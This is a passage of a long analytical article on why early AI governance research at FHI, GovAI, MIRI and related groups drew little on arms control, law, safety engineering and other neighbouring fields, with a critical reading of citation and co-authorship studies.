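# Why Early AI Governance Research Engaged Little with Neighboring Fields

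## The early field and the explanations proposed for its narrow reading

AI governance is the study of the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). It grew out of a small research community. Between about 2013 and 2021, much of the work on governing advanced AI came from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a handful of allied organizations. Many of these researchers feared that the technology could lead to human extinction.

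Older disciplines had spent decades on similar-sounding questions, such as how rivals agree to limit a weapon, how complex machines fail, and who pays when a product injures a stranger. Critics have repeatedly complained that early AI governance research made too little use of these disciplines, and some insiders make a similar complaint. Being "too insular" was one of the mistakes named most often by the 17 AI safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), though they were talking about the AI safety movement as a whole and agreed on little else.

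### The organizations, 2013 to 2021

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by long-serving member Sandberg (2024), the institute recruited from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics and tried to shield its researchers from ordinary academic pressures. Its first large subject was the ethics of human enhancement. It turned to AI around 2011, while a chapter of a book Bostrom was writing on existential risk grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). By 2013 three FHI researchers had also produced one of the field's earliest pieces of research, a model of a race between AI projects in which a winner-takes-all prize pushes the competitors to skimp on safety.

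In Berkeley, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked mainly on the technical problem of making a highly capable system safe by design. It was called the Singularity Institute until January 2013, when it changed its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University (MIRI, 2013). MIRI also studied governance, though to a lesser extent. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013) surveyed "societal proposals" for coping with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most tasks, along with proposals for confining such a system or building it to be safe.

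The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn announced Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding. A 2013 post, *Update on the establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, describes Tallinn's seed donation, a joint grant application with FHI, and an advisory board that included Stephen Hawking and the statistician David Spiegelhalter. FHI lent its administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, to CSER, where he became the founding executive director.

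AI governance became a research program of its own under Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces its origins to a group that Dafoe started at Yale in 2016, which led to a program at FHI in 2017 and then to the center that took its present name in 2018. At the end of that year, GovAI counted only five full-time researchers, plus affiliates in Europe and the United States. But with the program and a first research agenda, Sandberg writes, "the field had a name, a plan, and a home at FHI".

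Most people in the field worked from that agenda's definition. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, described the field as the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems", where "advanced" means substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than anything that existed in 2018. In his account, AI governance covers the institutions and incentives around the people who build and use these systems, while AI safety covers how to build them. Dafoe concentrated on extreme risks and listed four: totalitarian rule that nobody could overthrow, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values, and a slow erosion of values under competition. The field's subject was therefore narrower than its name suggests, and a topic such as a city police force's use of facial recognition was at its edge.

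In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of the early field (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), recommended $55 million over five years for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington. CSET was much larger than the field's existing organizations and of a different type. Its first head, Jason Matheny, had directed the research agency of the US intelligence services. According to Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, the center would be part of the university's school of foreign service and draw on its networks in security policy.

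GovAI left Oxford in 2021, which makes a convenient end to the early period. Its announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, says the move was triggered by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, offering Dafoe a senior post. The center's Oxford status depended on a dual appointment, which the university would not allow. Sandberg blames restrictions that the philosophy faculty's administration imposed. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since the announcement also lists lighter administration as an attraction of leaving. FHI stayed at Oxford under a freeze on hiring and fundraising and closed in April 2024.

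### Three ideas the researchers shared

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if everyone survived it. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would not count if civilization recovered.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good per dollar or hour. Much of its early work concerned global health. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, showed that health programs in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by several orders of magnitude, so a donor who doesn't compare them can lose 99 percent of the good the money could have done.

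Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, applies the same kind of comparison to people not yet born. Suppose the future could hold ten trillion lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save, on average, ten million of them, more than almost any health program could. The conclusion depends on how much weight one gives to very small probabilities and to people who may never exist, and many philosophers reject it for one of those reasons. Someone who accepts it will want to know which existential risks are largest and which have the fewest people working on them.

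Sandberg reports that FHI, influenced by effective altruism, chose topics where it could make the greatest difference beyond what others would do anyway. That rule steers researchers toward neglected questions, and it may also have led them to expect, before looking, that little useful work had been published.

### The neighboring fields

Critics of the field's narrow reading most often cite six older or parallel disciplines, each of which had at least one result that writers on advanced AI could have used.

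Arms control is the study of how rival states agree to limit weapons and check on one another. Its history suggests that agreements tend to cover only what states can inspect. The 1963 test-ban treaty, for example, left out underground explosions largely because Washington and Moscow could not agree on inspections. Science and technology studies examines how technologies and societies shape each other. In 1980, David Collingridge described a dilemma central to that work, that people can easily steer a technology only while they cannot yet foresee its effects. Scholars in the field later developed responsible research and innovation, a framework under which innovators should anticipate, reflect, include and respond.

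Risk regulation deals with how public bodies assess dangers and decide what to restrict. Related work on disasters splits a risk into the hazard, the exposure to it, the vulnerability of those exposed and their response. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) recount in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* that critics urged this scheme on existential risk researchers, whose early work had mostly examined one large hazard at a time. Safety engineers, who try to prevent failures in complex technical systems, had long debated the sociologist Charles Perrow's claim in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that small faults in complex, tightly linked systems will sooner or later combine in ways no operator can foresee. At least one early researcher, Matthijs Maas of GovAI, took up this idea and presented work on normal accidents in AI at a conference in 2018.

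Legal scholarship on who pays for harm included Steven Shavell's 1986 analysis of the "judgment-proof" firm. A company whose assets are smaller than the disaster it could cause has too little to lose for the threat of a lawsuit to make it careful enough. This is highly relevant to a technology whose worst case is extinction. Another neighboring field, AI ethics, was no older than AI governance. It studies harms from systems already in use, and *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* notes that observers often set it in direct opposition to the AI safety community. Its best-known early result came from Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found in 2018 that commercial programs for identifying gender from a photograph erred on up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Their outside audit revealed a gap that an average accuracy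 score had hidden.

Some people in the early field doubted how far such lessons would apply to AI. MIRI (2014) gave reasons to think that the safety problems of AGI are more than an extension of those of narrow AI, which is built for one task. Someone who believes this has less reason to study how engineers certify aircraft software, and might choose not to for that reason rather than out of ignorance.

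### Three senses of insularity

Insularity is a research community's tendency to cite, work with and be reviewed by its own members more than its subject requires. These three behaviors can occur separately.

Citation is the easiest of the three to measure. Jehn and colleagues use bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when their reference lists overlap, so a computer can sort thousands of papers into clusters. Collaboration is usually measured from co-authorship by calculating homophily, the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. That share needs a baseline, because if 80 percent of authors belong to one camp and 20 percent to another, pairing people at random would already put 68 percent of the links inside a camp. Review is the hardest to observe, because journals seldom disclose their referees and a self-published report may have had none.

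"More than its subject requires" is a judgment that none of these measures can make. Physicists mostly cite physicists, and nobody minds.

*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy, was a collaboration across institutions, but at first its review stayed within one community. Sotala had been a researcher at MIRI, and Yampolskiy held a post at the University of Louisville. MIRI first published the survey itself as an institute report, without a journal's peer review. Its announcement on LessWrong, a web forum central to MIRI's community, credited "a great many Less Wrongers" with comments on the drafts. A journal version followed a year and a half later, in 2015, in *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal whose referees had no particular reason to know arms control or law. The survey had more than 250 references, but because it was a survey of writing on AGI risk,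 the range of fields it cited could still be narrow.

Where a center's members work can also be a misleading sign of how widely they read. By 2021 most of GovAI's members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks, so the center was open to people from other institutions, but they may still have read the same books.

### Four proposed causes and two rival views

Writers on the subject have proposed four causes, but there are few direct tests of them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the content of AI safety and AI ethics research but left open the influence of funding and of disciplinary background.

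One proposed cause is the founders' training, which would have shaped where they looked for answers. A philosopher who starts thinking about AI treaties does not know the arms control journals or which terms to search for, so the question seems new and they work it out from first principles. The resulting paper goes onto the reading list for the next recruits, whom the same people select and supervise. University rules may have reinforced this pattern at FHI, where Sandberg recalls that senior hires with a home discipline outside philosophy were "nearly impossible to arrange". If training is the cause, the gaps should match the founders' backgrounds. Dafoe came from international politics, so GovAI should have been stronger on arms control than on safety engineering.

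One proposed explanation is concentrated philanthropy and shared networks. An applicant to a research council has to show reviewers from established disciplines some command of their literature, but an applicant to a donor who already believes in the danger can skip that. Sandberg describes both conditions from his time at FHI. In the lean years, members felt "strongly constrained" to write papers that other academics would recognize. Later, unrestricted grants left them free to expand where they thought they could do most good. Personal ties also contribute, because when one funder supports several small organizations, people move among them and recruit those they know. In *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published by Transformer, a news site whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, the independent researcher Alex Altair says that taking on an acquaintance is far easier than vetting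 a stranger. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) similarly attributed the barrier between AI safety and neighboring research more to limited access to people and knowledge than to disagreement about what matters.

Publishing outside journals would narrow what authors read by removing the referee. A journal editor who receives a manuscript on AI and liability sends it to a legal scholar, who asks why it ignores Shavell, and the author then reads Shavell. An institute report or a forum post skips that step. Legal scholars who follow their own journals also never come across the report, so nobody writes the reply that would have corrected it.

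Another explanation is urgency. For someone who expects transformative AI within ten years, a year spent learning arms control uses up a tenth of the remaining time. Dafoe's agenda cited a survey in which the median AI expert gave about a 10 percent chance of machines outperforming people at every task within a decade, and about 25 percent within two decades. It also warned newcomers that getting up to speed could take several months, compared with the years a mature field requires. Urgency can also strengthen the other causes. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Such delays give researchers a reason to avoid slow venues, but their work then goes without review by those venues' referees.

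There are two rival views of how much there is to explain. One is that the early field behaved as new fields do, since its few members needed a common vocabulary before outsiders had anything to respond to, and for a while they had mostly one another to cite. Jehn and colleagues found that research on global catastrophic risk began with a narrow set of philosophical discussions and branched out over time, and they point to the same pattern in research on degrowth, the idea of deliberately shrinking economies.

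The other rival explanation is that neighboring fields had little interest in AI governance. Dafoe wrote in 2018 that scholarly attention to the AI revolution was "negligible", and the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed researchers worried about existential risk from AI as "very fringe". This indifference could explain why early AI governance researchers had no co-authors to recruit in law or engineering and no sympathetic referees. It explains much less about the missing citations, because Perrow's book and Shavell's article were available to cite whatever Perrow's and Shavell's colleagues thought of superintelligence.

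| Explanation | What one should find if it holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' training | Gaps that match the founders' own education; recruits from law or engineering who bring their literature with them | Lawyers and engineers in the field who cite their home disciplines as rarely as the philosophers do |
| Concentrated philanthropy and shared networks | References and co-authors that narrow after the large grants arrive; wider reading in groups on research-council money | Equally narrow reading before the grants, or wide reading at an organization with the same funder |
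| Publication outside journals | More citations of neighboring fields in an author's journal articles than in the same author's institute reports | Journal versions that gain no such references |
| Urgency | Narrower reading among researchers who expect advanced AI sooner, and in the same person as forecasts shorten | No difference by expected date, or years spent on other slow projects |
| Normal for a new field | Other young fields that look alike at the same age and widen without a change of funder or venue | Fields of equal age that cited their neighbors much more |
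| Neighbors' lack of interest | Almost nothing on advanced AI in neighboring journals; approaches to outside scholars that met refusal | Outside scholars who wrote on the subject or offered help and got no answer |

Proof that the early researchers mostly cited one another would fit nearly every explanation in the table. Telling the explanations apart requires cases in which one condition changed while the others stayed the same. CSET shared a funder with GovAI but drew on a school of foreign service and Washington's security networks. A report that later became a journal article had the same authors but went through peer review. When GovAI left Oxford, its legal home changed but it kept much of its network. Its new advisory board consisted of Dafoe, Ord and three others whom it described as leaders in AI governance.

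## Citation and co-authorship studies

Three large studies have measured how separate researchers who worry about AI or human extinction are from other researchers. Two compare AI safety with AI ethics. The third maps writing on existential risk and on global catastrophic risk, a wider term that also covers disasters that kill a significant fraction of humanity but not everyone. All three studies found some separation, but none was designed to study early AI governance research, and some of their headline figures are weaker evidence than they appear.

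### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, and the other three specialize in AI ethics or in secure and trustworthy systems. They searched the papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, which left 11,831, and then used a language model to select the 6,442 whose main topic was safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms, and 609 matched both. They labeled authors by the terms in their papers. They kept the 4,564 authors with more than one paper, because including one-time authors would have made the co-authorship network too sparse to analyze.

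The main result is a homophily of 83.1 percent, which means that about five in six co-authorship links join two people from the same side. Whether that is high depends on what chance would produce. If 50 safety researchers and 50 ethics researchers chose co-authors at random, each would have 99 possible partners, 49 of them on the same side, so about half of all links would stay within a group. In that setting, 50 percent means that people choose co-authors without regard to field, and 100 percent means that nobody co-authors with the other side.

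The separate figures for safety (73.5 percent) and ethics (68.2 percent) are both lower than the overall one because a link between a safety author and an ethics author counts against both sides' figures but only once in the total. If 47 of 100 links join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 join one of each, then 83 links stay inside a group. Safety authors take part in 64 links (47 plus 17), and 47 is 73 percent of 64. Ethics authors take part in 53 (36 plus 17), and 36 is 68 percent of 53. These round numbers reproduce all three published figures to within half a point. They also imply that random pairing in this network would keep about 51 percent of links inside a group.

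To test whether the gap between 51 and 83 could be due to chance, Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with simulated ones from two null models. In the first, they kept every co-authorship but randomly reassigned the safety and ethics labels. In the second, they kept each author's number of co-authors but reconnected the links at random. They ran each model 1,000 times, and in both, the simulated homophily exceeded the real homophily in far fewer than 1% of runs.

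Chance therefore does not explain the separation between safety and ethics, but almost any two specialties would pass this test. Showing that these two are unusually far apart would require the same figure for other pairs of neighboring fields, which Roytburg and Miller do not give.

A bigger problem is that the labels come from the same papers that create the co-authorship links. If two people have two papers each, including one about safety that they wrote together, that paper alone makes half of each person's record about safety. Co-authors will therefore tend to share a label even if people choose partners without regard to field. Shuffling the labels removes this built-in agreement along with any real preference, so comparing the data with the null model can't separate the two.

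Read strictly, the definitions rule out any link between a pure safety author and a pure ethics author, since their joint paper would have to be purely about both. Every cross-link must therefore involve an author with a mixed record. These authors make up 51 percent of the 4,564, and the paper does not explain how they were assigned to a side. The real preference for one's own side is probably smaller than the comparison of 83 with 51 suggests, though the published figures don't show by how much. A label from outside the data, such as the subject of each author's doctorate, would avoid this problem and come closer to what people mean when they complain that a field ignores its neighbors.

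The abstract also claims that 5 percent of papers carry more than 85 percent of the connections between the two fields, but the results table counts authors rather than papers. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, then counted how many of these chains run through the best-connected people.

| Share of safety–ethics chains that pass through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
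|---|---|---|---|
| the top 1 percent of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| the top 5 percent of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

When the labels are shuffled, the top 5 percent of authors still lie on 86.4 percent of the chains. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people have many co-authors and lie on most short routes between any two others. Contact between safety and ethics depends on a small number of people, as does contact between any two random halves of the network. There is some evidence that these people work across the two fields more than most. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, homophily among the rest rose to 90.7 percent.

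The distance figures are also less one-sided than the summary. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, against 21.5 percent when the labels are random, which supports the idea of a divide. But according to the appendix of Roytburg and Miller, only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics authors can do so, compared with 23.6 percent of pairs of safety authors. An ethics author is thus slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety author than of another given ethics author, though at three steps the order reverses (1.8 percent for safety–ethics pairs against 2.3 percent for ethics pairs). The safety community seems fairly tight and the ethics community loosely connected, which gives some support to the charge that safety researchers are insular, but little to the idea that the two groups are closed off from each other.

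A smaller study suggests that the field is more open. *What holds AI safety together?*, a LessWrong post by social science doctoral students, analyzes 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, which the students picked by hand to capture what practitioners treat as the canon. The papers had 1,815 authors from 363 institutions, and over 95 percent of the authors belonged to one connected network. The students also calculated assortativity, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when links don't depend on the category being studied. It was 0.087, which they took as a sign that collaboration across institutions holds the field together. People who had worked at more than one institution made up less than a tenth of the authors, but more than 60 percent of the quarter with the highest betweenness, a measure of how often someone lies on the route between two others. The big AI companies were less central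 than the leading universities, even though Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each published more papers than any university.

This result does not contradict Roytburg and Miller's, because it concerns the mixing of universities, companies and nonprofits. A paper by a philosopher at Oxford and a philosopher at OpenAI crosses sectors but stays within one discipline. The sample is also open to objections, several of which readers raised under the post. Two hundred papers is few, and the reading lists behind them come partly from LessWrong itself. Fellowship programs borrow mentors from elsewhere, and their fellows may list a university as their affiliation, which would make universities look more central than they are. The papers also average at least nine authors each, and the method links everyone on a paper to everyone else on it, so a single connected network is not very surprising.

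### How often papers discuss the other field

Co-authorship data misses people who read each other's work but never write together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, comes closer to measuring that reading by examining the text of 3,555 papers. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings, from 2018 onward, of the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so for the other 1,780 papers they extended an existing collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints.

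A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, meaning how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions, and on integration, meaning how far it joins the two fields' ideas in one framework. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh called a paper disengaged if it scored below 3 on both, which covered 95.4 percent of the papers. Of the remaining 163, they classed 72 as coexistence (the paper combines both fields' concerns without discussing the other side's arguments), 59 as bridging and 32 as confrontation.

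The word "disengaged" makes the result sound worse than it is. In their discussion, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to take up the substance of the dispute, but their scores put a paper in the same category whether its author scorns the other field, has never heard of it, or had no reason to mention it. About 75 percent of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never refer to the other field, and a further 21 and 34 percent mention it only in passing. Most papers in most fields would do no better with respect to any one neighboring field, and without such a comparison it's hard to know how bad 95.4 percent is.

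Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's breakdown by topic suggests that subject matter explains much of the lack of engagement. About a fifth of the disengaged papers deal with robustness, such as stopping small, malicious changes to an image from fooling a classifier. None of the 59 bridging or 32 confrontational papers do. Someone writing about robustness has little reason to discuss racial bias in policing. Papers that do engage tend to address questions of value, such as whose preferences an AI system should follow and who should oversee it. These questions are close to the concerns of AI governance, so governance papers may well have engaged with ethics more often than 1 time in 20, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give no separate rate for them.

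The model's scoring is moderately reliable. The two researchers rated 272 of the papers themselves and compared their ratings with the model's using Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The researchers then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it and changed their ratings if persuaded. This raised the values to 0.68 and 0.62, but these are not independent evidence of reliability because the researchers had seen the model's answers. Errors of this size could change the number of bridging papers from 59 to 90, but they can't change the main finding much, because so many papers never mention the other field.

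Safety papers refer to ethics more often (roughly 40 percent) than ethics papers refer to safety (25 percent). Among papers that refer to the other side, 5.5 percent of the ethics papers set out to reject its framing, compared with 0.9 percent of the safety papers. This is the opposite of what one would expect if safety researchers were simply the inward-looking side. The neglect was mutual, which gives some support to the view that neighboring fields had little interest, at least in the case of AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not look at arms control, risk regulation or law.

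### Shared references

Jehn and colleagues come closest to addressing the original complaint, which was about what researchers read and cite. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalog of scholarly works, for documents containing "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", and found 3,437. They used bibliographic coupling to compare the documents' reference lists.

The method gives rare references more weight than common ones, so that a few famous books don't strongly link papers that have nothing else in common. Suppose two papers both cite *Superintelligence* and an obscure report. If 200 documents in the collection cite the book, it adds 1/200 to the strength of the link between the two papers. If nobody else cites the report, it adds 1/2. A program then groups the documents so that links are dense within each group and sparse between groups. After the authors read through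 the results and discarded whatever was off topic, 1,105 documents remained in ten clusters. One cluster holds the field's founding texts, and others cover AI, climate change, pandemics and food security. There is also a governance cluster, but it is mostly about solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), and AI governance did not form its own cluster.

About half of the 3,437 documents had no real connection to the main group, but much of this has causes other than fragmentation. Reference lists in OpenAlex are often faulty or missing, and many authors use "existential risk" to mean a threat to a single patient or a single industry.

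The literature on nuclear war has no cluster, although it is as old as the research on man-made climate change and concerns a catastrophe on the scale that existential risk research studies. Jehn and colleagues report that most of it shares no references with existential risk research, and suggest that nuclear scholars had their own community and vocabulary long before anybody spoke of existential risk. They say much the same about research on ecosystem collapse. Of the findings in these studies, the one on nuclear war bears most directly on arms control.

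The design's main weakness is that a document can enter the collection only if it uses one of the community's own two phrases, so the collection is limited to work by that community and by others who adopted its terms. The search misses a nuclear strategist's work on the end of civilization if it uses other words, however often existential risk researchers cite it. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the search missed a paper by some of their own group, on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war, for the same reason.

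Bibliographic coupling also misses direct borrowing, which is what critics say was lacking. It links two documents when they cite the same sources, not when one cites the other. Suppose someone at FHI had written a report on AI treaties that relied on three histories of nuclear arms control. If the histories cited diplomatic archives and the report otherwise cited works like *Superintelligence*, they would share no references, even though the report's author had done what the critics ask. Two literatures can therefore be weakly coupled despite a good deal of borrowing. The reference lists would show how often existential risk researchers cite nuclear scholars, but Jehn and colleagues did not publish a breakdown by discipline.

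Some of their results are evidence against insularity. All ten clusters share references with one another, though sometimes very few, and the climate cluster is linked fairly evenly to all the others. The AI cluster includes work by critics who think the danger is overstated, as well as articles on whether the law should treat an AI system as a person. So at least some legal writing drew on the same sources as writing about extinction.

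Authorship differs between clusters in a similar way. A small group of people wrote most of the founding texts, with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute writing far more than anyone else, and an even smaller group wrote most of the work on food security. No such group dominates the AI cluster. If the field had been closed to newcomers, one would expect to see it there, because about a quarter of each year's publications are about AI. However, the AI cluster also includes people who mention existential risk once and move on, which lengthens the list of authors without adding members to the community.

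Authorship is more concentrated by geography. Authors in the United States and Britain account for around 60 percent of the documents on existential and global catastrophic risk. *The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, reports that 58 percent of the most cited AI safety articles had American authors, compared with 20 percent for China and 15 percent for Europe. This fits the idea that personal networks mattered, but it has little to do with discipline, since American universities have many arms control scholars and lawyers.

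Jehn and colleagues conclude that the field is "still partially isolated from other research communities". Most of them work in the field, including five of the nine at CSER or ALLFED, a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after a disaster. Open Philanthropy paid for the study. Any bias from these ties would probably have made the conclusion more favorable to the field.

### The gap where AI governance should be

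These collections mostly miss the kind of document in which early AI governance research appeared. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, reasoning that they are unreviewed and that many later appear as conference papers. They also left out journals and technical reports, so Dafoe's 2018 agenda, an institute report, would not qualify for their network. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh extended the peer-reviewed collection from *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which acknowledges that including only peer-reviewed work omits a significant part of the field. Their extension added preprints but no forum posts. If authors cite outsiders less in work that is not peer-reviewed, the studies understate how insular the whole literature was.

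Another problem is that most of the papers Roytburg and Miller studied were published after the early period. Only 1,177 of the 6,442, or 18 percent, are from 2020 and 2021, the two years that overlap with it. The rest are from a time when AI safety had many more people and much more money.

Roytburg and Miller's keywords cause a subtler problem. Their appendix lists "AI governance" and "AI regulation" as ethics terms, and "AI arms race" and "existential risk" as safety terms. A paper on how governance could slow an arms race would match both lists and appear to connect the two fields, even if its author had never read a paper on ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers by venue, which has a similar effect. Any paper presented at one of the two ethics conferences counts as ethics, including one on governing superintelligence.

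In an older study, *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three scholarly databases for papers from 1985 to 2019 on technical safety, AI ethics and AI policy. Work on ethics grew steadily from 2003. Policy had "no significant amount of work until 2018", and even then there was so little that they saw no point in ranking the journals. They named three that had published some: *Computer Law and Security Review*, *Contemporary Security Policy* and *Ethics and International Affairs*. All three belong to neighboring fields. By 2019, some editors in law and security studies were therefore willing to print work on AI policy, which counts against the idea that these fields had no interest. The near-absence of policy papers before 2018 fits that idea well, but the databases would have looked almost as empty if the early researchers had been writing reports that no database indexes. Juric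 and colleagues also remark that ideas which appear only in preprints and blogs are harder to share, so others are more likely to reinvent them.

Searching for the field by name doesn't work either. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act*, searched the Web of Science database for work on the governance or regulation of AI and found about 6,000 studies. They then selected the 510 about the kinds of system that the European Union's AI law bans or treats as high-risk. The largest group, 186 papers, was about education, and the most central keywords were education, ethics and ChatGPT. This is a reasonable use of the term "AI governance", but it has almost nothing to do with the research program that Dafoe named.

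There seems to be no bibliometric study of early AI governance research itself. One should be feasible, because the field was small. Instead of searching by keyword, a researcher would collect everything that FHI, GovAI, CSER and their allies published on governance between 2013 and 2021, including forum posts, and then assign each reference to a discipline. This is mostly clerical for journal articles, since databases already sort journals by subject, but books, reports and many of the reference lists would need sorting by hand.

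The percentages would mean little without a comparison group, ideally papers on the same questions by people outside the network. Suppose 10 percent of the references in an FHI report on AI treaties were to arms control research, compared with 40 percent in a security scholar's article on AI treaties. The 30-point difference would be a fair estimate of how much less the report drew on arms control than its subject warranted. AI research in general would be a poor comparison because most of it isn't about treaties. Counting citations to early AI governance research in law and security studies journals would also help show whether scholars in those fields were reading it.

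If the same data included when and where each document was published, researchers could also make comparisons that might distinguish between the proposed causes. The acknowledgments would show who had commented on drafts, which is almost the only record of informal review.

In a citation count, a footnote that names Perrow would count as much as a paper that works through his argument about accidents. Someone would still have to read a good sample of the papers to find out which kind of citation was more common.

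## The founders' training and the literature their texts cite

People who attribute the field's narrow reading to its founders' training usually mean training in philosophy and economics. They argue that scholars from these two disciplines, who mostly cite work in their own discipline, started the field and passed the habit on to everyone they recruited. This explanation depends on who the founders were, on citation habits in their disciplines, and on whether a person's degree is still evident in their writing years later. The evidence is strongest on the last point.

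### What the early researchers studied

The researchers fall roughly into two generations, divided by 2016, when Dafoe started his group at Yale.

| Researcher | Training | Place in the field |
|---|---|---|
| **Active before 2016** | | |
| Nick Bostrom | Philosophy (doctorate, London School of Economics), with earlier degrees in physics and computational neuroscience | Founder of FHI |
| Anders Sandberg | Computational neuroscience (doctorate, Stockholm) | FHI |
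| Stuart Armstrong | Mathematics (doctorate in geometry, Oxford) | FHI |
| Carl Shulman | Philosophy (Harvard), then law school at New York University | MIRI, later FHI |
| Robin Hanson | Physics and philosophy of science (Chicago), then social science (doctorate, Caltech) | Economist at George Mason University, FHI associate |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Self-taught | Co-founder of MIRI |
| **The GovAI generation** | | |
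| Allan Dafoe | Political science (doctorate, Berkeley), after leaving a program in science and technology studies | Founder of GovAI |
| Miles Brundage | Science and technology studies (doctorate, Arizona State) | FHI, later OpenAI |
| Carrick Flynn | Law (Yale) | FHI and GovAI |
| Jade Leung | Engineering (Auckland), then an Oxford doctorate on who governs strategic technologies | Co-founder of GovAI |
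| Ben Garfinkel | Physics, mathematics and philosophy (Yale), then international relations (Oxford) | GovAI |
| Remco Zwetsloot | International relations (Oxford), then political science (Yale) | GovAI, later CSET |
| Matthijs Maas | International relations, then law (doctorate, Copenhagen) | GovAI affiliate |

Only one of the six people in the older group, Hanson, is an economist, and he is an unusual one. He took two degrees in Chicago and spent about nine years as an AI researcher at Lockheed and NASA before he started his doctorate. The older group is better described as philosophers and people from the mathematical sciences. None of them had trained in political science, science and technology studies, or the engineering of dangerous machines. Shulman had been to law school, but his best-known work from these years is about the economics of embryo selection and races between AI projects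 rather than law.

The GovAI generation's training looks very different. By 2018 GovAI had five full-time researchers, and its staff and close associates included people trained in political science, law, engineering, and science and technology studies. If a few people with the right degrees were enough to make a field read more widely, GovAI should have been reading widely by then.

New recruits came largely from effective altruism, where the old pattern was stronger. In the Effective Altruism Survey, run by the research group Rethink Priorities, computer science, mathematics, economics and philosophy have repeatedly been among the subjects that respondents most often studied. Philosophy's place on that list is surprising because it is a small subject at most universities. But the survey describes who was likely to hear about the field rather than who entered it. Its respondents are volunteers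 from the whole movement, most of whom never worked on AI, and the table shows that GovAI hired a very different mix.

A researcher's interests may also come before his training. On a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers organization within effective altruism, Dafoe said he had wanted to study AI since he was an undergraduate and had looked for a discipline that would let him (Wiblin and Harris 2018, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world for the possibility that…*). He tried one, left it, and then got "distracted" by war and peace between great powers. According to the Oxford Martin School's biography, *Allan Dafoe*, he later worked on that subject at Yale, where he also taught the final statistics course for doctoral students in political science. Someone who picks a discipline to suit his questions will cite that discipline, but his questions explain the citations as much as his degree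 does.

Dafoe didn't think background mattered very much. He told Wiblin and Harris that intelligence and drive were the most important traits in a doctoral student, and that people from outside the most useful disciplines could probably retool within a year. That view leaves the field open to people from any background, but it also implies that a newcomer can learn what matters from a neighboring discipline fairly quickly, which a lawyer or an engineer might dispute.

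### How economists and philosophers cite

The standard evidence on economics is *The Superiority of Economists*, by Marion Fourcade, Etienne Ollion and Yann Algan (2015). They counted how often the flagship American journals of economics, political science and sociology cited the top 25 journals in each discipline in the 2000s. In the *American Economic Review*, 40.3 percent of citations were to the leading economics journals, 0.8 percent to those of political science and 0.3 percent to those of sociology. At that rate, articles with 50 references would average about 20 citations to leading economics journals and 0.4 to leading political science journals.

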